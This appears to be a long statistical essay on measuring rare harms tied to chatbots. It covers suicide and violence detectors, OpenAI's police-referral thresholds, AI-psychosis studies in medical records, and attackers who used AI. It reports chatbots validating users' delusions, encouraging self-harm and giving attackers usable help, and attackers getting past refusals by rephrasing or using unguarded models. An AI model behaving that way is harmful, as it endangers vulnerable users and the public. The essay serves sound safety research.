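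When true cases are rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. If the detector in the example caught every true case, the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 12.5% to 13%. If its specificity rose to 99.9%, the share would be 59% (calculations). In *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, Kumari reports a similar improvement in a different field. In OpenAI's internal tests, a new classifier for images of child abuse gave reviewers 48% fewer images to check and found about as many abusive ones, so each flag was about twice as likely to be correct. Reviewers can usually confirm that an image is abusive by looking at it, but nobody can confirm an intention by reading a message.

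Human review also helps. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the real cases among the 11,410 flags and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. They confirm about 1,280 real cases and 500 false ones, so 72% of confirmed cases are real. However, the whole process now finds 85.5% of true cases instead of 95% (calculation). This assumes that reviewers and software make unrelated mistakes, but a convincing piece of dark fiction might fool both. Experts also disagree with one another. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging replies, not users, but it is probably no easier to judge whether a user is in danger.

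The same arithmetic explains why OpenAI's estimates are so sensitive to measurement. To estimate prevalence from a count of flags, an analyst has to remove the false ones:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that a detector with 95% sensitivity flags 0.242% of users. The implied prevalence is 0.15% if the detector's specificity is 99.9%, 0.045% if it is 99.8%, and 0.20% if it is 99.95% (calculations). A small difference in specificity can therefore change the estimated number of users apparently planning suicide by a factor of three or four. OpenAI does not explain in its post how it corrected for false positives, so its 0.15% figure is better read as a rough order of magnitude than as a measurement.

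### Predicting who will die

A flag for suicidal planning is correct if the person was writing about planning suicide. Predicting a death by suicide is much harder. At the global suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 1.73 of every million users would die by suicide in a given week. A detector that flagged 90% of them in advance, with 99.9% specificity, would correctly flag 1.56 people and wrongly flag 1,000, so about one flag in 640 would be correct.

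| What the detector looks for | True cases per million users in a week | Sensitivity and specificity (assumed) | Real flags (calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 1,500 | 95%, 99% | 1 in 8 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 700 | 95%, 99% | 1 in 16 |
| Suicide in the coming week | 1.73 | 90%, 99.9% | 1 in 640 |
| Killing someone in the coming week (from the world rate of homicide victims) | 0.98 | 90%, 99.9% | 1 in 1,130 |

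For half of the suicide flags to be real, the specificity would have to be 99.9998%. Reading the messages more accurately can't achieve that, because even a perfect detector of suicidal planning would flag 1,500 users per million in a given week. If everyone who died by suicide that week were among them, only about one in 870 flagged users would die (calculation).

Clinical prediction has the same weakness, even with medical records and face-to-face interviews. Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues reviewed suicide prediction models in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019). Most of the models were good at ranking people by risk, but for most models, no more than 1% of the people labelled high-risk later died by suicide.

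Results for violence look better, but they come from groups in which violence was common. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled studies of nearly 25,000 people, many of them prisoners or psychiatric patients. Typically, about 41% of those rated higher-risk by a violence assessment later committed a violent offence. The assessments had a sensitivity of about 92% but a specificity of only 36%, so in a population where one person in 1,000 becomes violent, about one positive result in 700 would be correct (calculation).

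Whether one true case per 640 flagged users is good enough depends on the response. Showing a crisis line to 640 people is a small imposition for the chance to reach one who would otherwise die, even if few of them call. Sending the police to 640 homes is far more intrusive. An effective response also makes the detector look less accurate in any study that checks predictions against deaths, because a user who gets help and survives counts as a false positive.

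### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the shooter's first account in June 2025. Human reviewers banned the account and considered referring it to police, but did not because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". According to the letter, OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public, despite having a system meant to catch banned users who return. According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), her conversations about firearms and violence continued until the month of the attack.

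The automated detector therefore worked on the first account. The referral decision and the search for returning users failed, and a high published sensitivity for the detector would not have revealed either failure. The ban may also have made the danger harder to see, because OpenAI had not connected the later conversations with the person or the earlier flag.

How clear the warning was is still disputed. Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, and its attorney general says the company refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. AP's *OpenAI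 says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) notes that the shooter already had a history of mental health contacts with the police.

The case shows that a company can hold a relevant warning and not act on it. It can't show how often such warnings precede an attack, because people looked at this account again only after its owner had killed someone. Estimating that would require knowing how many users OpenAI banned for similar conversations and what they did afterwards. If OpenAI had banned 1,000 such users (an invented number) and one committed murder, referring all of them would have meant 999 reports about people who did not.

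Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, describes two similar cases from the same period. OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting, but not a teenager in Texas who acted out detailed school shootings with the chatbot. Employees know of no violence by the Texas teenager since, which may mean that the decision not to report him was right, or only that nobody has heard of any violence he committed.

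### Moving the referral threshold

In June 2025, OpenAI's test for referring an account was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, or planning of such harm, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). The company later loosened the test, and O’Leary explains that it now allows for a user who may be about to commit an attack without ever mentioning its target, means and timing. She writes that OpenAI would refer the banned account under the new criteria. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automated thresholds.

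O'Leary dates the change only to "several months" before her letter of 26 February 2026. Global News asked for the exact date and got no answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). Without that date, outsiders cannot compare referrals before and after the change.

The number of referrals has clearly grown. Mint, citing people familiar with the matter, reports roughly 15 to 30 a year under the old practice. OpenAI says it made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, at least about 27 times the earlier rate (calculation). The rise could come from looser criteria, better detection, more users or more threats. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many users the referrals came from, which countries they went to or how many led to an arrest.

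Lowering the reporting threshold catches more future attackers, but it also reports more people who would never have attacked anyone. The additional reports are weaker because the clearest cases were already above the old threshold. The returns can fall quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of a company's users will commit a serious attack in the coming year unless someone stops them.

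| Threshold | Referrals | Future attackers referred | Future attackers missed | Other people reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 4 | 16 | 21 |
| Middle | 800 | 12 | 8 | 788 |
| Loose | 5,000 | 18 | 2 | 4,982 |

Going from strict to middle takes 97 extra referrals for each additional attacker, and going from middle to loose takes 700. Whether either step is worth it depends on how much harm a false report does. OpenAI has argued that over-enforcement can distress a young person and their family, for example if the police turn up unannounced. Users who fear being reported may also stop confiding in the chatbot, which would leave less to detect.

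Suppose the police stop one in five of the attackers referred to them, and a missed attack is as bad as 500 false reports. A referral is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 101, so the middle threshold is barely justified and the loose one is not. If a missed attack is as bad as 5,000 false reports, both are justified (calculations). The data can show how many people each threshold affects, but someone has to decide how many false reports are acceptable. WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* reports that 21 American prosecutors asked AI companies to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. Referring people to crisis teams would make a false report less harmful and so justify a lower threshold.

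Following up the people referred is not enough to check whether the referrals were accurate. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said that he owned no guns. Rijo recounts a Brazilian case in which police held a farmer for 54 days over an alleged plan to kill his son. The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages and not the chatbot's replies. Both referrals may have saved a life, but an arrest does not prove that an attack would have followed, so it is a poor substitute for seeing what the person would have done.

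OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. The report would be far more informative if it gave the number of flags, the share that reviewers confirmed, the outcome of each referral after a fixed period, and the number of attackers later found to have had an account that nobody referred. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations that show a fixation on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the accounts of users who have several such conversations. These measures may well be sensible, but they will make monitoring harder, because users who move to another product disappear from the company's data.

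### Missed events and a clean record

The rule of three assumes that the observer would have noticed any event that happened. Suppose instead that a company learns of only a fraction *s* of the events among its users. With a true rate *r* and *n* person-years, it should expect to hear of r × n × s events. Setting that number to 3 gives the corrected upper bound:

r ≤ 3 / (n × s)

With 300,000 person-years and no known event, the upper bound on the event rate is 1 per 100,000 person-years if the company hears of every event. The bound rises to 2 per 100,000 if the company hears of half the events, 10 if it hears of a tenth, and 100 if it hears of one in a hundred.

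The company can also use the suicide rate to estimate what share of suicides it hears about. At the world rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, it should expect 27 suicides in those 300,000 person-years. If it knows of none, it is probably hearing of at most about 11% of them (3 / 27).

A company learns of an event through monitoring only if the person leaves some sign in the conversation, the detector flags it, and someone finds out what the person did and connects it to the account. A better detector raises only the second of these probabilities. If they are 50%, 90% and 20%, then *s* is 9%, and the bound is 11 times as high as it would be if the company learned of every event (calculation).

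The correction also assumes that the missed events are like the known ones. That assumption fails if a chatbot encourages users to hide their plans, because the company would then be least likely to learn about the deaths the chatbot contributed to.

### Estimating what the detector misses

A developer can estimate the detector's part of *s* by having people read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations can't find the cases the detector missed.

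In the earlier example, 75 of the roughly 989,000 users whom the detector left unflagged were true cases, or about one in 13,200. Reviewers would therefore have to read a week of conversations from about 13,200 unflagged users to expect to find one missed case, and from about 264,000 to expect 20, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. A small sample with no missed cases is weak evidence that the detector misses few, as the next table shows using the rule of three and the 1,425 true cases that the detector flagged.

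| Unflagged users reviewed, with no missed case | Missed cases per million users, upper bound | Sensitivity, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4,940 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 297 | 83% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 98% |

So even if reviewers check 600 unflagged users and find no missed cases, the detector could still be missing more than three-quarters of the users at risk. Rarer cases require larger samples. To show that a detector catches at least half of all cases, reviewers need to check about 3/c unflagged users and find no missed cases, where c is the number of confirmed cases per user. That is about 2,100 users for suicidal planning, and 300,000 for credible threats of violence if the detector confirms 10 per million users (calculations).

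Reviewers also make mistakes, and in a large sample their false positives can outnumber the real cases. If they wrongly identify a risk in one in 1,000 unflagged users, a sample of 264,000 will produce 264 false positives alongside the 20 real cases. The detector would then seem to miss about 1,060 users per million instead of 75, and its estimated sensitivity would fall from 95% to 57% (calculation). A second, independent reading of every apparent miss would remove most of these errors.

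Sampling more heavily where misses are likely also helps. Most detectors produce a score, and many missed cases probably fall just below the threshold. Suppose 60 of the 75 missed users are among the 20,000 unflagged users with the highest scores. Reading the conversations of 5,000 of these users, chosen at random, would find about 15 missed cases, whereas reading those of 5,000 drawn at random from all unflagged users would probably find none. A developer can also run a second detector over all the conversations, as in the Ash audit, and check how many of the second detector's confirmed cases the first one caught.

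Both shortcuts work badly for users whose messages look ordinary. The other 15 missed users in the example are scattered among nearly 970,000 people with low scores. For a 95% chance of finding even one, reviewers would need to read the private conversations of about 194,000 of these people (calculation), most of whom are in no danger. Even a perfect reviewer will miss someone who gives no sign in writing.

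## Case reports, health records and national statistics

Relatives, doctors and coroners often know about suicides or assaults that the provider never hears of. Researchers can start from their reports. This material ranges from one patient's story to a national count of deaths, and most of it provides little evidence about cause.

### Single cases

A detailed case report can establish the order of events. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* describes a 26-year-old medical professional in California who had just worked a 36-hour on-call shift. During a sleepless night, she asked GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, to help her talk to her brother, who had died three years before. The chatbot replied that it could not replace him but later wrote that she was "at the edge of something". She entered a psychiatric hospital believing she could reach him through the chatbot. Her doctors read the logs,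 and Joseph Pierre, the psychiatrist who led the report, says she had shown no sign of the belief before that night.

The logs are good evidence that the chatbot helped shape the delusion. But we can't tell from them whether she would have become psychotic without it, since she was also grieving, badly short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Live Science that in a single case it may be hard to tell whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one that had already begun. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors concluded that the chatbot was one of several factors and not the main cause.

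Doctors can sometimes learn more about whether a drug caused a reaction by stopping it, watching whether the reaction fades, and cautiously starting it again, but nobody can do this after a suicide. Collecting more case reports doesn't solve the problem, because doctors write up the patients in whom a chatbot seemed to matter and leave out users who stayed well and people who fell ill without a chatbot.

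### Volunteers' accounts and press reports

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts that people had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project, between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and others wrote the remaining 90. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Five accounts described harm to others, and four described a death by suicide. (The group's chief executive is one of the paper's authors. Two others have OpenAI funding for unrelated research.)

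Four of the 185 accounts (2.2%) described a user's death. This is not a death rate among chatbot users, because people wrote to the group only if they believed that a chatbot had done harm. Nobody checked the accounts against medical or legal records, so they don't establish that chatbots caused the deaths. Other people had to report these deaths, so the group won't hear about a death if nobody close to the user knew about the chatbot.

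The absence of other outcomes from the paper is even harder to interpret. The form for relatives had boxes for deaths and arrests but none for suicide attempts or violence, so these were recorded only if a relative thought to mention them. Morrin and colleagues warn against taking the lack of a report as evidence that an outcome did not occur. The clinicians also agreed perfectly on which accounts described a suicide but poorly on which described harm to others, with an agreement score of 0.27 out of 1.

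Incident databases collect press reports rather than private accounts, and can list the same event many times. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched two such databases for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or had failed to discourage it, then examined the matching entries.

| Database | Year | Matching entries | Individual cases among them |
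|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | 2024 | 8 | 1 |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | 2025 | 77 | 3 |
| AI Incident Database | 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| AI Incident Database | 2025 | 12 | 6 |

Most of the other entries in the OECD monitor were duplicates or composite stories, such as articles about how chatbots in general reply to suicidal users. In the AI Incident Database, two composite stories had pushed the estimated number of harms in 2025 above 10,000, because the counting software tried to include everyone the stories referred to.

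Removing the duplicates and composites therefore reduces the increase in the OECD monitor from nearly tenfold to threefold. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American conversations about suicide or self-harm also tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million a year. If the risk per conversation were constant, we would expect cases to triple too, as they did from one to three, but counts this small are consistent with almost any trend.

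The paper estimates that inadequate replies in such conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while their share of replies fell from 60% to 33%. The 60% comes from OpenAI's tests on conversations chosen for their difficulty, so both totals are probably too high. They also count replies, not deaths. The paper's more useful point is that a raw count depends on how dangerous the product is, how many people use it and how readily anyone reports a case.

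Compulsory reporting will not supply the missing data soon. Neither California's law nor New York's, which takes effect in 2027, would require a report of a single suicide because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, both cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control over a system.

### Searching medical records

Health records improve on press reports because the number of patients is known. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness (Fortune, 2026). They reported in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* that they found relevant mentions of chatbots for 126 patients and possible harm for 38. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes cases in which a chatbot apparently reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or worsened an eating disorder.

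The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone in the search and 30% of those whose notes mentioned a chatbot in a relevant way (calculation). Neither figure is the risk for a patient who uses a chatbot. The 30% is too high because doctors are more likely to record chatbot use when it seems harmful, for example when a chatbot told a patient to stop eating. The 0.07% is a share of all patients, including those who never used a chatbot and those who used one without telling anybody.

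Unrecorded use is probably very common. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys of the general public or existing chatbot users in which roughly 25% to 50% used chatbots for mental health. There are almost no good figures for patients. If a quarter of the Danish patients had used chatbots this way, that would be 13,500 people, and the use would appear in the notes of about one in 107 of them (calculation).

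The count of 38 is therefore a minimum for the number of patients whose doctors could have noted possible harm, but not for the number harmed by chatbots, because a note can be wrong about the cause. For example, a doctor may note that a patient became more paranoid while using ChatGPT, but paranoia can itself lead someone to spend all night questioning a chatbot. Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear rise over time in notes about potentially harmful use, under a heading that calls the cases the tip of the iceberg. More use, more harm or more attentive doctors could each explain that rise.

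Bergson and colleagues published a larger American search in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October 2026. They looked for chatbot-related psychosis among 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched for keywords such as "ChatGPT", according to the abstract of their preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. They classified 28 patients, or 0.013%, as having AI psychosis, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it.

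According to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 cases and triggered symptoms in three. These are clinical judgements made from notes with an unvalidated rating system. It was the first psychotic episode for 61% of the 28, compared with 29% of those who had AI delusions but no recorded use. The researchers suggest that early psychosis may make people more vulnerable to a chatbot, but doctors may also ask more questions about a first episode than about later ones.

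Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for agreeing too readily with its users, but ChatGPT's use was also growing quickly. Mengesha and colleagues put its weekly users at 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. Even if there had been 140 million throughout 2023 and no growth in 2026, over 80% of all use in the study period would have come after the release. Growth alone would then put about 23 of the 28 cases after it (calculation). GPT-4o may still have been more dangerous than its predecessors, but the timing of 28 cases cannot show whether it was.

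John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told the Harvard Gazette that he had expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis in the news, but it never came (*What to make of AI psychosis*, 2026). His experience is evidence against the problem being very common, but it is consistent with the Vanderbilt count. At the Vanderbilt rate of 0.013%, a clinic with 5,000 patients would see an average of 0.65 cases over more than three years, and about half of such clinics would see none (calculation).

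When a health record doesn't mention chatbot use, it may be only because nobody asked. If doctors asked every patient and recorded the answer, a missing mention would usually mean no use. They would also need to ask what the conversations were about. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they tell it.

Even perfect psychiatric records would miss many of the events that matter most. Someone who dies by suicide without seeing a psychiatrist has no psychiatric notes to search, and psychosis is at most a precursor to an act of harm.

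### National statistics

Death registers include people who never saw a doctor, which makes national suicide figures an obvious place to look. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If nothing changed from one year to the next, chance alone would give each year's count a standard deviation of √49,000, or about 221. The difference between two years varies more, because both counts vary:

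√(2 × 49,000) ≈ 313

1.96 × 313 ≈ 610

A change of fewer than about 600 deaths could therefore be due to chance. A real change has to be about 880 deaths to have an 80% probability of being detected (calculation).

If 600 extra deaths can go unnoticed in the national total, so can a large effect on a small group. Suppose a million Americans use companion chatbots heavily and would otherwise have 144 suicides a year, in line with the national average rate. If the chatbots multiplied their risk by five, there would be 576 extra deaths, and the national total could look normal. If half the population used chatbots, a relative risk of 1.024 among users would add about the same number of deaths (calculations).

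These figures assume a constant underlying rate, but the real rate changes. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports that suicide rates in the United States rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018 and have stayed near record highs since. The rise averaged about 1.8% a year, and an increase of that size at today's numbers would be roughly 860 deaths (calculation). It levelled off about four years before ChatGPT came out, so the trend can change for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

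A fall in suicides is equally weak evidence that chatbots are safe. Suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34 fell 4% between 2023 and 2024, but without chatbots they might have fallen 2% or 6%.

Researchers can try to predict what would have happened without a suspected cause by fitting a model to earlier months, then compare the forecast with the actual count. This method, called an *interrupted time series*, works best when the suspected cause arrives suddenly. On 31 March 2017, Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a schoolgirl's suicide. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues (2019) analysed monthly American suicides in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. At ages 10 to 17, they found 29% more suicides in April 2017 than their model predicted, and an estimated 195 extra deaths by the end of the year. Although the story is about a girl, the increase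 was statistically significant only among boys.

Daniel Romer reanalysed the data in *PLOS ONE* in 2020. His model allowed for the upward trend and for the tendency of high months to follow one another. Boys' suicides had already risen in March, before the series was released, and the April rise was no greater. He found no effect in later months, and a small increase among girls in April that was not statistically significant. Bridge and colleagues disputed his reanalysis in a published comment.

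Whether the series appears to have increased suicides can depend on the choice of model. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country usually has 130 youth suicides in April, and that this year it has 160 in March and 165 in April. April then has 35 more deaths than usual, an increase of 27% or about three standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance. But it has only five more than March. The two comparisons use the same data but make different assumptions about how many deaths there would have been without the series.

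Romer's objection is strong enough to leave the 195 deaths in doubt, though it does not show that the series was harmless.

Chatbots are a harder case than a television series because people started using ChatGPT over several years after its release, so there is no single month in which to look for a jump.

### Starting from the deaths

A *case-control study* starts with the rare event, so researchers don't have to observe huge numbers of people. They identify people who died by suicide (the cases) and similar people who did not (the controls), and find out how many in each group had used a chatbot beforehand. Suppose 100 of 150 cases had used one and 50 had not, so the odds are 100 / 50 = 2. If 75 of 150 controls had used one, their odds are 75 / 75 = 1. The *odds ratio* is then 2 / 1 = 2. For rare events, the odds ratio is almost equal to the relative risk.

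If p1 is the share of cases who used a chatbot and p0 the share of controls, the number of cases needed for 80% power, with as many controls, is

n = 7.85 × (p1 × (1 − p1) + p0 × (1 − p0)) / (p1 − p0)²

When half of the controls are users, an odds ratio of 2 means that two-thirds of the cases are users. By the formula, a case-control study then needs about 133 cases and 133 controls, whereas a study that followed users and non-users would need 168,000 person-years in each group. The province of Noord-Brabant alone has more than enough suicides in a year to supply the cases.

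| Share of controls exposed | Cases needed for an odds ratio of 2 | Cases needed for an odds ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,400 | 43,700 |
| 5% | 510 | 9,200 |
| 50% | 133 | 1,890 |
| 90% | 490 | 5,650 |

All the calculations use one control per case. The case-control design works best when about half of the controls are exposed. It is less efficient when the habit being studied is rare, such as talking to a companion chatbot all night, or when nearly everyone uses chatbots.

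A *self-controlled* study compares each person with themselves at another time. For 200 people who died, researchers might compare chatbot use in the final week with use in a week two months earlier. If 60 used it heavily only in the final week and 30 only in the earlier one, the odds ratio is 60 / 30 = 2. The other 110 did the same in both weeks, so they don't affect the ratio. This design controls for stable characteristics, such as sex, childhood or a long-standing diagnosis, but not for a crisis that began in the final week and led to both the heavy use and the death.

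Researchers could measure use far better by linking a provider's logs to death records. The provider would send users' names and dates of birth, but not their conversations, to a body that holds the records. That body would report which users had died and how. Among 10 million American users, about 1,440 would die by suicide in a year at the national rate. Comparing their logs with those of 1,440 living users could detect an odds ratio as small as about 1.23 for a feature or habit that half of the living users shared (calculations).

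Such a study would contain no non-users. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, compare research on platform data to studying smoking only among people who buy cigarettes. Linked logs are better suited to comparing kinds of use or versions of a model. Parikh and colleagues note that a change in a platform's safety filters creates a natural experiment, because users don't choose when it happens. At the world suicide rate, about 2,770 people would die by suicide among 800 million users during the two weeks an update was in place. Comparing this with the two weeks before would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 7.5%, if researchers could link every death (calculation).

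### Distress, memory and privacy

These studies need only small numbers, but they don't assign anyone to use a chatbot. People in distress may seek one out, and they are more likely to die by suicide. The table shows an invented population of 10 million in which the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Each year, 140 per 100,000 distressed people die by suicide, compared with 7 per 100,000 others. Thirty percent of distressed people confide in a chatbot, compared with 10% of others.

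| | Distressed people (suicides) | Other people (suicides) | Suicides per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confide in a chatbot | 150,000 (210) | 950,000 (67) | 25.1 |
| Do not | 350,000 (490) | 8,550,000 (599) | 12.2 |

In this calculation, users die at about twice the rate of non-users even though the chatbot is harmless. A case-control study in this population would find an odds ratio of about 2, and a larger study would find the same ratio with a narrower confidence interval.

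A survey by Varadarajan and colleagues suggests that this worry is realistic. All 202 respondents had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support, and most were already in clinical care. Their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden others, and feeling like a burden is associated with suicidal thoughts. Those who had considered suicide in the past year reported more harmful behaviour from chatbots than the rest. The chatbots may have treated them worse, or these respondents may have raised more dangerous subjects.

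Researchers can match cases and controls on earlier diagnoses, treatment and suicide attempts, but records capture distress imperfectly. Researchers also have to match on distress measured before the chatbot use began. If a chatbot makes people despair, matching on their later distress will hide part of the harm. Other differences between users and non-users can bias the estimated harm downwards. In a survey that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 73% of American adults without a high-school diploma rarely or never used AI, against 41% of graduates, and less educated people tend to have worse health.

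Finding out who used a chatbot is also difficult, since the cases have died and can't be interviewed. If relatives know about only half of all use in both groups, a true odds ratio of 2 would appear as 1.5. If bereaved families search the person's phone and find 80% of use, while the controls' relatives know of 50%, a harmless chatbot used by half of each group would appear to have an odds ratio of 2 (calculations). Researchers should therefore measure use the same way in both groups, preferably from logs rather than relatives' memories.

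But logs contain some of the most private writing people produce, and the dead cannot consent to its use. Providers also face lawsuits over these deaths, which gives them a reason not to investigate. An independent body could hold the linked data and release only totals, but someone would have to compel or persuade the companies to take part.

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, have begun smaller-scale research on chat logs from living patients, which they hope will help to explain AI psychosis (López González, *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*). These logs could show whether delusions or long nights of chatting came first. Estimating the effect on suicide would also require logs from people who died and from comparable people who did not.

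## Attacks: few perpetrators and a short record

Researchers with the right records would have many suicides to study, but mass-killing attacks are so rare that even complete records would contain only a few. Attackers also differ from ordinary users, which changes what an analyst can conclude from a count of zero.

### Why a billion harmless users prove little

Biological attacks that kill many people have a base rate close to zero, so coincidence would be a poor explanation if several followed the release of a new model. It would be a more plausible explanation for shootings and simple bombings, which happened regularly long before chatbots existed.

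The main difficulty is choosing the denominator. Suppose that a billion people use a chatbot for a year, that one in 100 million of them (ten people) makes a single attempt at a mass-casualty attack, and that every attempt fails. By the rule of three, the rate is at most 3 successful attacks per billion users a year. That is a low rate per user, but ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per attempt (calculation). If the company gains another billion users who would never attack anyone, the bound per user halves, but the bound per attempt stays at 26% and the data are still compatible with about three successful attacks a year.

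Attackers can also adapt to a refusal by rephrasing the request, switching to another chatbot or downloading a model without safeguards. If a chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests and its mistakes are independent, someone who tries 200 versions of a request has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer (calculation).

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists online, tested 27 leading models with almost 2,500 prompts. About a third of the replies would have given an attacker usable help, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. Open models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request. Finding no attacks linked to one well-guarded chatbot may therefore mean only that attackers used other models.

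A single attack can also cause most of the harm. Suppose small attacks kill 50 people a year, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills a million. The rare attack adds an average of 1,000 deaths a year, or 95% of the expected total. Yet there is a 98% chance that no such attack happens in 20 years (calculations), in which case the average over those years would be 50 deaths a year, well below the long-run average of 1,050.

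### Attacks and plots in which someone used AI

The number of known cases depends on what researchers count. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network, has documented at least five lone attackers who consulted chatbots beforehand, according to The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization*. In *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI*, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Tech Against Terrorism uses the broadest definition, which includes mass violence without an extremist motive. Its tracker lists more than 30 public cases linked to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag.

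In most cases with public details, the perpetrators used AI for research and planning. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the man behind the Las Vegas vehicle explosion of January 2025 asked ChatGPT about explosives and avoiding the police, and that a 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates. The main suspect in the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, researched explosives with a chat program, according to CNBC's *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025). Indian investigators allege something similar about a man accused over the Red Fort car blast, which killed 11 people (Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026)).

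These records show that the perpetrators used AI, but not that they would have failed or given up without it. Extremists have long learned from internet forums, social media and messaging apps (Small Wars Journal, 2025). The dispute over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where a student killed two people, is partly about whether ChatGPT made a difference. Florida's attorney general says ChatGPT advised the gunman on when and where he would find more people. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not responsible for the crime (Broadband Breakfast, *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year*, 2026).

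The number of AI-linked plots can rise without AI causing more attacks. Suppose a region has 100 plots every year, and the share of plotters who use chatbots rises from 5% to 40% because people in general are using them more. The number of AI-linked plots then rises from 5 to 40, while the total stays at 100. To see that the total had not changed, researchers would need to count all plots, including those without AI.

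Researchers could also compare how often plots succeed with and without AI. If a quarter of plots succeed without AI and half succeed with it, a study needs about 55 plots of each kind for 80% power. ICCT's count averages about six AI-linked plots a year, so collecting 55 would take about nine years (calculations). Even then, the comparison could mislead, because people who plan with a chatbot may be younger, more isolated or less skilled than other plotters. Police also find some plots because of the chat logs, which would make AI-assisted plots look less successful.

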